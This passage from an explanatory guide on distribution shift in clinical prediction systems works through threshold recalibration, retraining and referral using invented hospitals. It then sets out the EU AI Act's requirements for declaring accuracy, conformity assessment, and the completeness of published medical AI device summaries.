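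The method has two further limits. It cannot be used if the hospitals have no kind of patient in common, because there is then no shared population to compare. It also works only for errors that can be averaged over cases, which excludes measures such as F1. The share of alerts that are correct is excluded too, because the number of alerts also changes. The provider can instead compare sensitivity and specificity, which are the same at hospital B as at A.

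### Which cause is most common

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, applied this method to tabular data, which record the same facts for each case, as hospital and credit records often do. They trained models on US census, taxi journey and road accident data from one state, city or year and tested them on data from another. Accuracy fell by more than eight percentage points in 169 pairs of places or periods. In 87% of these pairs, concept shift caused more than half of the loss.

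They attribute this to tables leaving out facts that affect the outcome. A model trained in California to predict whether people earn over $50,000 was 81.7% accurate there and 71.4% accurate in Puerto Rico. The affected groups included graduates in management, law and education, so the researchers suspected that the missing factor was language. When they added a measure of English proficiency, accuracy in Puerto Rico rose to 79.7%. The same addition made no significant difference in South Dakota, so a missing input that explains the loss at one site may be irrelevant at another.

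Concept shift does not always dominate. It caused only 13% of the performance loss when Liu and colleagues tested a model of public health insurance in New York on data from seven years later. The data also contain no hospital records, and the 87% figure applies only to large losses. Later work still treats concept shift as normal in tabular data. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024), which covers 7,650 shifts from one place to another in census data, warns that source data may reveal little about the target. *Beyond Reweighting* (2024) finds that the visible change in the mix of cases can help predict the size of the unseen change in how inputs relate to outcomes. A provider that sees a very different patient mix at a new hospital should therefore not assume that the mix is the only difference.

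### Matching measures to causes

| Cause | First measure to consider | Main way it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Label shift | Recalibrate the risks and reset the threshold | The relation between inputs and outcomes has also changed |
| Covariate shift | Reweight the training data or collect more of the difficult cases | Those cases are hard for any model |
| Concept shift | Label local cases and retrain, or change the inputs | Too few local labels, or faulty ones |
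| Cases absent from the source | Block or refer them, or narrow the intended purpose | Staff cannot handle the referrals |

### Label shift: recalibration and a new threshold at hospital B

Under label shift, the provider can correct the displayed risks without retraining the model. If π_S and π_T are the deterioration rates at the source and the target, then

new odds = old odds × [π_T / (1 − π_T)] / [π_S / (1 − π_S)]

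For hospital B the factor is (4/96) / (10/90) = 0.375. A displayed risk of 47% is equivalent to odds of 0.89. Multiplying these by the factor gives odds of 0.33, or a risk of 25%, which matches the share of B's alerts that are correct. *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts* (2023) tested an adjustment of this kind on 30 medical image tasks. The adjustment needed an estimate of the local disease rate but no new labelled images, and it led to better decisions than current practice.

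The correction does harm if the diagnosis is wrong. If B's patients simply arrive healthier, which is covariate shift, 47% was already the right figure and the correction nearly halves it. A small review of alerts can usually show which shift occurred. Among 40 alerts, about 10 would be correct under label shift and about 19 under covariate shift.

The threshold needs the same correction. A hospital that wants an alert whenever the true risk exceeds 10% would need a threshold of about 23% on the original scale. Suppose the provider tests a stricter threshold at hospital B, with a sensitivity of 65% and a specificity of 96%:

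| Per 1,000 patients at hospital B | Original threshold | Stricter threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Correct alerts | 32 | 26 |
| Missed patients | 8 | 14 |
| False alerts | 96 | 38 |
| Share of alerts that are correct | 25% | 40% |
| Net benefit, w = 1/9 | 21 | 22 |
| Net benefit, w = 1/2 | −16 | 7 |

The change removes alerts from about 64 patients, six of whom deteriorate. It avoids 9.6 false alerts for each additional deteriorating patient missed. Staff who would accept nine false alerts for each correct alert should be almost indifferent between the thresholds, while staff who would accept only two false alerts should clearly prefer the stricter threshold.

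But the stricter threshold has a sensitivity of 65%, below both the 75% the test plan requires and the 70% the nurses' paper score achieves. If the alert replaced the paper score, hospital B would miss 14 deteriorating patients per 1,000 instead of 12. If nurses kept using the score and it still caught 70% of the patients the alert misses, the two together would catch 65% + 0.7 × 35% = 89.5%. The stricter threshold is therefore defensible only as an addition to the paper score, and only if a live trial shows that nurses don't over-rely on the alert.

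If staff accept at most two false alerts per correct one, the original threshold fails too, because its net benefit is negative. The provider then needs a model that separates the patients better.

### Covariate shift: new weights or more data

Reweighting the training data gives more influence to the kinds of patient that are common at the new site, but it doesn't always help. As *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers* (2021) explains, a model flexible enough to fit the true relation for every kind of patient will learn it without weights, given enough data. Weights help a model that is too simple to fit every kind well, because they make it fit best for the kinds most common at the new site.

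Cai and colleagues tried both remedies on models that predict employment from census data. One model's training data contained too many people aged 25 or under. Reweighting the data raised the model's accuracy in the general population from 69% to 80%. Another model was trained only on people aged 25 or under, so there were no older people in its data to give more weight. New data covering all ages raised that model's accuracy from 66% to 73%.

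In the first case, reweighting worked because the data contained enough older people. The division of the loss alone would normally have suggested collecting new data, since the largest part, about 5 points, came from cases that were rare in training and only 2 points came from difficult cases common to both populations. The provider should therefore also check how many cases of each kind it has before paying for more.

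Some methods for covariate shift can create a different problem. Cai and colleagues examined one that trains a model to represent source and target satellite images similarly. Compared with ordinary training, it reduced the performance loss from differences between the images from about 7.4 points to 1.7, but raised the loss from a changed relation between images and correct answers from about zero to 5.3, so the total hardly changed. The second loss rose because the method represented images similarly even when their correct answers differed.

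The 12 points lost to the patient mix at hospital C may be difficult to recover, because the system already had a 35% error rate on older patients at hospital A. If a model trained on many more older patients does no better, the provider needs more informative inputs, such as a measure of frailty, or has to leave these patients to staff.

### Concept shift: local labels, retraining and different inputs

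The provider needs outcomes from hospital C to learn how older patients there respond to treatment, because reweighting A's data cannot show this. In the Puerto Rico example, Liu and colleagues added 250 local cases to the training data. Accuracy improved more when the cases came from the groups where the relation had changed most than when they were chosen at random. Hospital C should therefore review mostly patients aged 65 or over, but it still needs a random sample of all patients for the test.

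Yang, Soltan and Clifton (2022) make the best direct comparison of remedies in *Machine learning generalizability across healthcare settings*. They took models that detect covid-19 in emergency patients from four groups of English hospitals and moved each model to the other three groups. They then used the model unchanged, reset its threshold with local data, or continued its training on local data, with a target sensitivity of 85%.

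| Average for models from the other groups | Oxford | Portsmouth | Birmingham | Bedfordshire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity, unchanged | 76% | 67% | 71% | 86% |
| Sensitivity, local threshold | 80% | 79% | 88% | 86% |
| Sensitivity, local retraining | 81% | 80% | 86% | 86% |
| AUROC, unchanged or local threshold | 0.866 | 0.869 | 0.860 | 0.915 |
| AUROC, local retraining | 0.873 | 0.889 | 0.870 | 0.925 |

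Changing the threshold produced nearly all the gain in sensitivity, and retraining improved the ranking of patients only slightly. This suggests that the models' scores had moved up or down at the new hospitals more than their ranking had worsened. Since changing a threshold is much easier than retraining, a provider should try it first and retrain only if the ranking is also poor. A lower threshold normally increases false alerts as well as sensitivity, so the provider has to check both.

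Retraining can also make the model worse at what it did well before. Yang and colleagues call this catastrophic forgetting, and tried to prevent it by changing the model in small steps. If the provider wants to sell one version everywhere, it has to test the retrained model at hospitals A and B again. Selling separate versions avoids the forgetting problem, but the provider then has to test each one. If the local records have selective labels, the retrained model will also learn the local doctors' testing habits.

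A provider may be able to avoid some concept shift by removing inputs whose meaning differs between hospitals. *Physiological Trajectories and Observation Patterns in ICU Mortality Prediction* (2026) tested whether data on which measurements staff took, and when, improve predictions of death in intensive care. In models trained on the MIMIC-IV database, these data improved predictions within MIMIC-IV but not across the hospitals of the eICU database, where they made predictions slightly worse when every hospital counted equally. In models trained on eICU's many hospitals, the same data improved predictions both in other eICU hospitals and in MIMIC-IV. A provider with data from only one hospital therefore has good reason to leave such inputs out, while one with data from many can test whether they improve predictions across hospitals.

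More elaborate training methods have often failed to improve performance under shift. Liu and colleagues compared 22 algorithms, including several designed to withstand shifts, and their ranking changed from one shift to another. *Prediction of Survival Outcomes under Clinical Presence Shift* (2025) cites a study in which several leading methods failed to improve predictions of death across the eICU hospitals, and another that found a similar result across years in a different hospital database.

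### Unfamiliar patients: input checks and referral at hospital C

If the provider has no suitable data, it can stop the system from answering when an input check finds a missing blood count, an impossible temperature or a combination of readings unlike anything in the training data. The system then shows no risk score and refers the patient to a nurse or doctor.

Such a check only detects unusual inputs. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026) tested a shift detector on tabular data in which the researchers had altered either the frequency of the outcomes or their relation to the inputs. Changing the relation severely reduced accuracy, but the detector raised no more alarms than without a shift. Changing the frequency barely affected accuracy, yet the detector flagged these changes wherever they noticeably altered the inputs. An input check would therefore not protect hospital C's older patients, whose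 readings look familiar. Referring cases with low confidence has a similar weakness, because a model can be highly confident in a wrong prediction.

The provider can instead refer a group in which a labelled test has found poor performance. Suppose hospital C refers everyone aged 65 or over. The system then handles 40% of patients with an error rate of 5%, and makes 20 errors per 1,000 patients admitted instead of 290. But 600 of every 1,000 patients now depend on staff. If the staff's error rate for them is e, the overall rate is

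0.4 × 5% + 0.6 × e

If the staff are wrong about 45% of older patients, hospital C still has an error rate of 29%. The staff's error rate on these patients, e, would have to be below 38.3% to meet a pass mark of 25%, and down to 15% to match hospital A's 11%. Nobody can judge the referral without measuring e, and a provider that reports only the 5% leaves out most of the patients.

An error rate of 5% is also weak evidence that the system is safe for the younger patients if few of them deteriorate, so the provider still has to show adequate sensitivity in this group.

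Referral can also fail when too many patients are referred, as happened in the first Thai clinics to use Google's eye software. A hospital that refers 60% of its patients needs enough staff to see them promptly, and should ask whether a system that handles only the easier 40% is worth its cost.

Narrowing the intended purpose has the same effect on paper. For example, the provider could sell the system to hospital C only for patients under 65. But a busy nurse may forget the restriction, and the law requires the provider to consider foreseeable misuse. Having the software show no score for older patients is safer than instructing nurses to ignore the score.

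### Who should accept these trades

At hospital B, the stricter threshold saves nurses 58 false alerts per 1,000 patients, but six more patients deteriorate without an alert. At hospital C, referral protects older patients from a bad prediction but denies them any benefit from the system, and it gives staff more work. In both cases, patients bear most of the risk, but other people make the choice.

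The provider is a poor judge if it decides alone, because fewer false alerts and a 5% error rate both help to sell the product. The hospital also has an interest in saving staff time. Nurses know best how many false alerts they can handle before they start ignoring them, but they should not decide on their own how many missed patients are acceptable. Before the test, clinicians, nurses and patient representatives at the hospital could reasonably agree on the weight of a false alert and the maximum number of missed patients. The provider would supply the counts for each option.

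Hospitals will choose different thresholds. The provider can offer several only if it has tested each one, and a hospital's agreement to a threshold does not release the provider from its duties under the AI Act.

### The order of measures in Article 9(5)

The AI Act does not let providers choose freely among these measures. Article 9(5), in the text published by the European Commission, sets an order:

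1. Eliminate or reduce the risks through design and development, "in as far as technically feasible".
2. Where appropriate, add mitigation and control measures for the risks that cannot be eliminated.
3. Give deployers the required information and, where appropriate, training.

Retraining, recalibrating and removing an unstable input belong to the first step. Input checks and referral belong to the second, and a warning in the instructions belongs to the third. At hospital C, the provider should therefore find out whether retraining can reduce the error among older patients before it resorts to referring them all. Warning that the system is less accurate for older people would not be enough if a better model were feasible. Feasibility depends on what data the provider can obtain, so the provider should record what it tried and why it stopped.

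The three steps can also be combined. Article 9(4) requires providers to consider how measures interact. For example, the safety of a stricter threshold depends on whether nurses keep using the paper score. The provider must also take into account the knowledge and training it can expect the deployer's staff to have. A referral rule that works in a university hospital may fail in a small one with a single doctor on duty at night.

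The provider has to judge whether the risk that remains after these measures is acceptable, both for each hazard and for the system as a whole. At hospital C, the hazards include missed younger patients, delays for older patients and nurses taking a missing score as a sign that a patient is safe. A low overall risk does not make up for an unacceptable risk from one of these hazards. The Act does not set a figure for acceptable risk or name the person who decides. The pass marks and weights in the test plan are the best available basis for the decision.

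### Retesting and the decision to release

Once the provider has chosen a remedy, the system needs a second test on new patients. Suppose the provider instead compares five remedies on the 300 patients from the first test, and the true error rate with each is 25%. If the five results were independent, the lowest measured error rate would average about 22%. Results on the same patients are related, which makes this underestimate smaller but doesn't remove it.

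The second test can require many patients. If retraining at hospital C removes the six percentage points of error added by concept shift, the overall error falls to 23%, just below a pass mark of 25%. The provider would need about 4,800 new patients to have a 90% chance of showing that the error is below the mark. Looking for a bigger improvement may be cheaper than proving a small one. Changes to input checks and referral rules also need a new test, preferably a silent trial that measures how many patients the system refers and how quickly staff could see them.

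The provider then has three options:

- **Release** the system if it meets every pass mark in all the settings it is intended for, and the residual risks are acceptable.
- **Restrict** it if it fails only for patients, sites or devices that the software can recognise in advance, and staff can care for the excluded patients safely.
- **Withhold** it if it fails more widely, or if nobody can tell beforehand which cases it will get wrong.

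If the result is inconclusive, the provider should test the system on more patients and treat the result as a failure until those patients are available. Withholding the system can also harm patients, since a hospital without it may miss cases it would have detected. The provider should therefore finish the test quickly and compare the system with current care, but should not lower a pass mark after seeing the result.

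Hospital B could install the system with its original threshold if staff accept nine false alerts per correct one and the system meets the other pass marks with the planned confidence. If staff accept only two false alerts per correct one, the provider should withhold the system from B. Hospital C could use it for patients under 65 once the provider has shown adequate sensitivity in that group and the hospital has measured how well its staff assess older patients. The software should show no score for patients aged 65 or over until a retrained version passes on new patients of that age from C, at which point the provider can lift the restriction.

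## Declaring accuracy and limits, and checking the declaration

A provider that releases the alert system has to tell each hospital how well it works and where it doesn't. The EU AI Act requires the provider to document this in instructions for use, which go to the hospital as the deployer, and in a technical file, which the provider keeps and must show to authorities and independent assessors.

### What the instructions for use must state

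Article 15(3) requires the provider to declare the system's levels of accuracy, and the metrics behind them, in the instructions. Article 13 adds most of the detail. In the amended text, which Eduverse reproduces, the instructions must be "concise, complete, correct and clear" and include:

- the accuracy for which the provider has tested the system and which deployers can expect
- known and foreseeable circumstances that may change the expected accuracy
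- when appropriate, performance for particular people or groups
- when appropriate, specifications for the input data, or other relevant information about the training and test data
- changes to the system that the provider planned in advance, its expected lifetime and the maintenance it needs

The words "which can be expected" matter most for distribution shift. At hospital A, 47% of alerts were correct, but hospital B should expect only 25% to be. If the provider knows this and declares only the 47% figure, it has not told hospital B what performance to expect.

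The provider could hardly leave out group results here, even though the Act requires them only "when appropriate". The system does much worse on older patients, so a hospital's age mix is a known circumstance that changes accuracy, and the Act requires the provider to disclose such circumstances in every case.

The provider should state the confidence interval, the number of patients, the site and the date of the test, even though Article 13 does not require them. Without these details, a hospital cannot judge whether to expect the same 80%.

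Many developers already publish a model card, a short document that Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed in 2019 for stating a model's intended uses, test data and results by group. A good one can supply much of the declaration, but the instructions must also cover the rest of the system, including the alert threshold and what happens when a blood count is missing.

### An entry for the alert system

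A short entry could read like this (the details are invented):

> These figures are for version 2.3 at the standard alert threshold. Hospital B ran the system in a silent trial on all 18,500 adult inpatients admitted between October 2025 and October 2026. Of these, 740 (4%) deteriorated, and the system raised an alert at least two hours beforehand for 592 of them, a sensitivity of 80% (95% interval 77% to 83%). It raised 2,368 alerts, of which 25% were correct (23% to 27%). At hospital A, where 10% of patients deteriorate, a test on 4,000 patients in 2025 gave the same sensitivity (76% to 84%), and 47% of alerts were correct (43% to 51%). The system was wrong there about 5% of patients under 65 and 35% of older patients. These figures cannot be relied on for patients aged 65 or over at a new hospital until a local test has confirmed them. At hospital C, the system was wrong about 45% of patients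 in this age group, and it shows no score for them there. The figures do not apply to children, patients without a blood count, patients who use a breathing machine at home, or hospitals where fewer than 4% of patients deteriorate.

The provider could truthfully call the same system "89% accurate" at hospital A. That statement leaves out that software that never raised an alert would be 90% accurate there, and that the system's accuracy at hospital C is only 71%. It also leaves out how many patients were tested. The 95% interval runs from about 81% to 94% if the provider tested 100 patients, and from 88% to 90% if it tested 4,000.

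The longer entry also lets a buyer work out what to expect. The trial at hospital B had 1,776 false alerts among 17,760 stable patients, so specificity was 90%. If sensitivity and specificity stayed the same at a hospital where 2% of patients deteriorate, only about 14% of alerts would be correct, which is a good reason to exclude such hospitals.

### The technical file

The European Commission's *Annex IV* lists the minimum contents of the technical file. The provider must describe its test procedures and the main characteristics of its test data, and explain why its metrics suit the system. It must give the expected overall accuracy and the accuracy for specific groups. The file must also contain test logs and "all test reports dated and signed by the responsible persons". The word "all" helps an assessor because a provider that ran three tests and declared the best result must also keep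 the other two reports on file.

Small and medium-sized companies, and some slightly larger ones, may submit simplified technical documentation. The amended Article 11, published by EUR-Lex, requires the Commission to provide a form for this and independent assessors to accept it. A shorter form would do little harm as long as it still requires every test report.

*Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2025) shows how to make such a file traceable. It sorts the Act's duties into 11 requirements, divides these into 48 smaller ones and assigns 66 checks to them. Each check is either a test or a control (a review of documents and procedures), and applies to the data, the model, the company's processes or the final product.

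They applied the scheme to software that the Swedish vehicle maker Scania is developing to detect cyberattacks on the networks inside vehicles. An assessor can start from a legal duty and follow it to the evidence:

| Duty | Check | Evidence for the Scania system |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness (Article 15) | Drift detection | Monitoring for changes in network traffic, for example after new firmware, with retraining or review if the data shift |
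| Documentation (Article 11) | Origin of the data | Vehicle recordings, attack types, collection conditions, firmware versions and known gaps, such as few rare timing attacks |
| Documentation (Article 11) | Validation evidence | Detection rate, delay under heavy traffic, performance with noise, calibration curves |
| Record-keeping (Articles 12 and 18) | Lineage | Links from raw recordings through processing scripts and training data to the installed model |

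The lineage row is the most useful for checking a declared figure because it connects the installed version to the data behind it. But the published example contains no test results, and many of its entries describe what the company should record rather than what it found. Only 13 of the 66 checks are tests. The model card check is whether standard documentation exists and is kept up to date, so a card that said only "89% accurate" might pass. A provider that copies the scheme should put the measured figure and its interval in each row that calls for a test.

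### Five checks on a declared figure

An assessor or buyer can check a declaration in five steps, starting with the cheapest.

1. **Trace the figure to a test report.** The report should give the software version, alert threshold, sites, dates and number of cases. If there is no report, or it concerns an earlier version, the figure has no support and the buyer can stop there. The Act does not give buyers access to the technical file, so a hospital should make access a condition of the contract.
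2. **Compare the people tested with the people on whom the system will be used.** The test plan's list of conditions of use is a good starting point. If only the mix of patients differs, the buyer can reweight the group results to match its own patients. If a group is missing from the test, the buyer has no figure for it.
3. **Look for measures that the provider chose after seeing the results.** The assessor compares the declaration with the dated test plan. Warning signs include a planned measure that is missing from the declaration, a pass mark just below the result and a threshold that the plan doesn't mention. An undated plan is no protection at all.
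4. **Recompute the figures from the raw results.** A table with one row per patient, showing site, date, age group, alert and outcome, is enough. The assessor should first compare the number of rows with the number of admissions, because exclusions can matter more than arithmetic, as they did in the study of Epic's second sepsis model. Without raw data, the assessor can still check whether the figures fit together. A sensitivity of 80%, a specificity of 90% and a deterioration rate of 4% imply that 25% of alerts are correct. If the declaration says 40%, it contains a mistake or combines different tests.
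5. **Repeat the test on local cases.** A hospital can start by running the system on past patients and reviewing 100 randomly chosen alerts. If the declared 25% is right, fewer than 17 or more than 33 correct alerts would be unlikely. This doesn't measure sensitivity, because missed patients have no alert, so the hospital also needs a sample of patients who deteriorated. Fifty of them would usually expose a sensitivity of 60% where the provider declared 80%.

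The local test cannot replace the other four. A sample of 50 deteriorating patients is far too small to confirm that sensitivity is above 75%, so the hospital still depends on the provider's larger test for that.

### Who checks before the system is sold

The European Commission's *Article 43* and the 2026 amendment set out who must check a system before sale. For some systems, this is a notified body, an organisation that a national authority has approved to assess products independently.

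| System | Who checks under the AI Act |
|---|---|
| Biometric systems in Annex III | Provider or notified body if the provider has fully applied harmonised standards or the Commission's own specifications, otherwise a notified body |
| Other Annex III systems, such as hiring, credit and education software | Provider |
| AI in medical devices and some other products | Whoever the product law requires, usually a notified body |
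| AI in vehicles | Nobody (vehicle law applies) |

Until there are standards on accuracy and robustness, most providers of biometric systems will need a check by a notified body, unless the Commission issues its own specifications. If the police or immigration authorities will use the system, a market surveillance authority does the check instead. A maker of a regulated product may be able to avoid an outside check if the product law allows it, but only if it applies harmonised standards, or the Commission's specifications where these exist, that also cover all the AI requirements.

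The hospital alert would normally go to a notified body under medical-device law. Software that ranks job applicants would not, although both are high-risk.

It is reasonable to argue that providers should assess their own systems, because they know the data and the software best and outside assessors may be scarce. Article 43 requires the Commission to consider whether notified bodies have enough capacity before it extends their role to other Annex III systems. Outside assessors are also less independent than they may seem. Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues (2026) note in *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* that scholars have criticised the use of private bodies that have contracts with the providers they assess.

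The main argument against self-assessment is that the provider chooses the metrics, the pass mark and the test data, and then judges the result. Jacobs and colleagues, who work for Germany's accreditation body, add that the provider assesses its quality system only once and nobody outside monitors it afterwards. They also point out that most custom-made medical devices need no outside assessment even when the risk is high, so AI in them does not count as high-risk under the Act's product route.

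The argument against self-assessment is stronger for hiring and credit than for medicine, because outcomes are known only for the applicants who were accepted. These selective labels hide mistakes that a hospital would eventually notice. An employer that buys hiring software should run the five checks itself, since it is quite possible that nobody outside the provider has.

The 2026 amendment has strengthened the outside check on regulated products. Jacobs and colleagues complained that the Act did not require notified bodies to assess the quality systems of companies that put AI in these products. Ten days after their article appeared, the amendment came into force and required notified bodies to assess those systems and keep them under surveillance. The Council of the European Union (2026) describes the change as a technical correction. The change widens the gap between the two routes,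 because outside bodies will repeatedly check the maker of the hospital alert but never the maker of the hiring software.

### How complete published declarations are

The AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems do not apply yet, and Europe has no public list of AI medical devices that could be used to count what companies declare. The best evidence comes from the United States, where the FDA publishes summaries of the devices it clears. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (Lin, Jain and colleagues, 2025) covers the summaries for 691 devices cleared up to July 2023.

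| Item in the public summary | Share of devices |
|---|---|
| Number of test sites | 18.4% |
| Demographic characteristics of the people tested | 4.5% |
| Results for subgroups | 8.7% |
| Sensitivity | 24.0% |
| Share of positive results that are correct | 6.2% |

Among devices whose summary gave the number of sites, the median was four. By the formula used earlier for the next hospital, four sites are too few to say much about performance at a fifth. The share of devices with reported subgroup results rose from 2.5% before 2021 to 19.3% afterwards, but the share with reported safety assessment results fell from 36.8% to 13.4%.

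*Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (Windecker, Baj and colleagues, 2025) examined 903 devices listed up to August 2024. Of these, 505 had a clinical performance study on record, and 218 had summaries stating that there had been none. Among the 505, 28.7% had information on sex subgroups and 23.2% on age subgroups, or about 16% and 13% of all 903 devices. This information did not always include a separate accuracy figure for each group.

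Newer devices are not much better documented. According to *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*, 15.5% of 168 devices authorised in 2024 had a summary that reported race or ethnicity, and fewer than a fifth had complete figures for sensitivity and specificity.

*Scoping review of regulatory transparency in AI-based radiology software* found that none of 20 products approved in Japan came with complete demographic information for tests of the software alone. For 16 of them, the only information about the test cases was their number. One product's report was more useful because it gave separate results for scanners from four makers. Sensitivity for lung nodules was similar on all of them, between 65% and 69%, but false positives ranged from 1.3 per patient on Canon scanners to 2.9 on Siemens scanners. A hospital with Siemens scanners needs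 to know about the higher false-positive rate, which an average across all scanners would have hidden.

A company may have run a test even if its public summary omits the figure. The FDA may have seen results that it did not publish, and a device's manual may contain more than its summary. But a hospital choosing between products can use only the results it can see, so for most of these devices it could not get past the second of the five checks without asking the manufacturer.

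### When compliance records stand in for evaluation

Even a complete record can mislead if people use it for the wrong purpose. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*, argue that people often treat data collected for monitoring or compliance as if it came from a comparison between systems. Their example is automated driving. California collected reports of "disengagements", in which a test car's automated driving ended and a human took over. A company that tests on quiet roads will tend to report fewer of these than one that tests in a busy city, even if its software is worse. Federal crash reports can also mislead, because they do not include the distance driven and a company with more cars on the road will have more crashes to report.

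One proposal is for people to agree on an "evaluation contract" before they compare systems. The contract would state which ability they want to measure, how often the system had the chance to fail, the conditions of use, how the data were recorded and who controls the data.

Readers can make the same mistake with accuracy declarations. Suppose a rival company declares that 40% of its system's alerts are correct, measured at a hospital where 10% of patients deteriorate. Comparing that figure with the alert system's 25% at hospital B would make the rival look better, even though 47% of the alert system's alerts were correct at hospital A, where 10% of patients also deteriorate.

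The best reply is that compliance data can support a comparison once someone supplies the missing information. Lin, Guo and colleagues describe a study of the robotaxi company Waymo that compared crashes over 7.14 million miles without a human driver with benchmarks for human drivers. Waymo's own mileage records made the comparison possible, but the company's involvement made the study less independent. Lin, Guo and colleagues accept that such data are stronger evidence for the roads and conditions studied, and that their own proposal is still conceptual.

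A declaration under the AI Act also has a better basis than a crash count, because the provider must test against metrics set in advance for a stated purpose. The critique therefore gives good reason not to rank products by their declared figures, but much less reason to distrust a figure reported with its population, dates and definitions.

### When an accurate figure measures the wrong thing

Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026), in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, raise the deeper objection that a provider can disclose everything about an accurate system and still not justify the decisions people base on it. They imagine an employer whose software predicts whether applicants would stay for a year. Managers take a low score as a sign of poor diligence and reject the applicant. The prediction may be accurate, but it doesn't measure diligence,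 because people also leave jobs over bad working conditions or for better offers.

More data of the same kind would not help. Let o be everything in the employer's records and z a hidden quality such as diligence. Any assumed relation q between the two gives a joint distribution

p(o, z) = p(o) · q(z | o)

that matches the records exactly. One choice of q makes low scorers lazy and another makes them victims of bad managers, and the records cannot show which is right.

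Mukundan and colleagues would therefore require a "Validity Case" for each claim behind an important decision. The institution would have to state the claim, show that the data measure what it says they measure, justify applying the evidence to the people concerned, and name who must answer a challenge. In the hiring example, an assessor would make the employer withdraw the claim about diligence. The employer also could not reject applicants automatically until it had evidence about the kinds of people it had never hired.

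One reply is that a system can be useful even if nobody knows exactly what its score measures. If fewer patients die on wards randomly assigned to show the alerts than on wards without them, hospital B has a good reason to use the system. Mukundan and colleagues agree that a randomised trial can show such a benefit, but only for the outcome measured and the combination of software, staff and procedures tested. For example, a trial showing that software saves doctors time on paperwork does not show that patients are safer.

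The stronger reply is that disclosure lets outsiders discover a bad measure. The Michigan researchers could explain much of the gap in the first Epic model's results because they knew the company had defined sepsis by billing codes. If they had been given only an AUROC, they could have shown that the model did worse at their hospital but not why. As Mukundan and colleagues acknowledge, the AI Act also goes beyond disclosure, since Article 10 requires providers to record their assumptions about what the data measure.

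How much the objection matters depends on the system. Mukundan and colleagues accept that software can validly detect diabetic eye disease in photographs, because the disease has a clinical definition and leaves visible signs on the retina. Doctors can also define and check whether a hospital patient is deteriorating. Diligence and "job suitability" are much harder to define, and providers of hiring software may assess their own systems.
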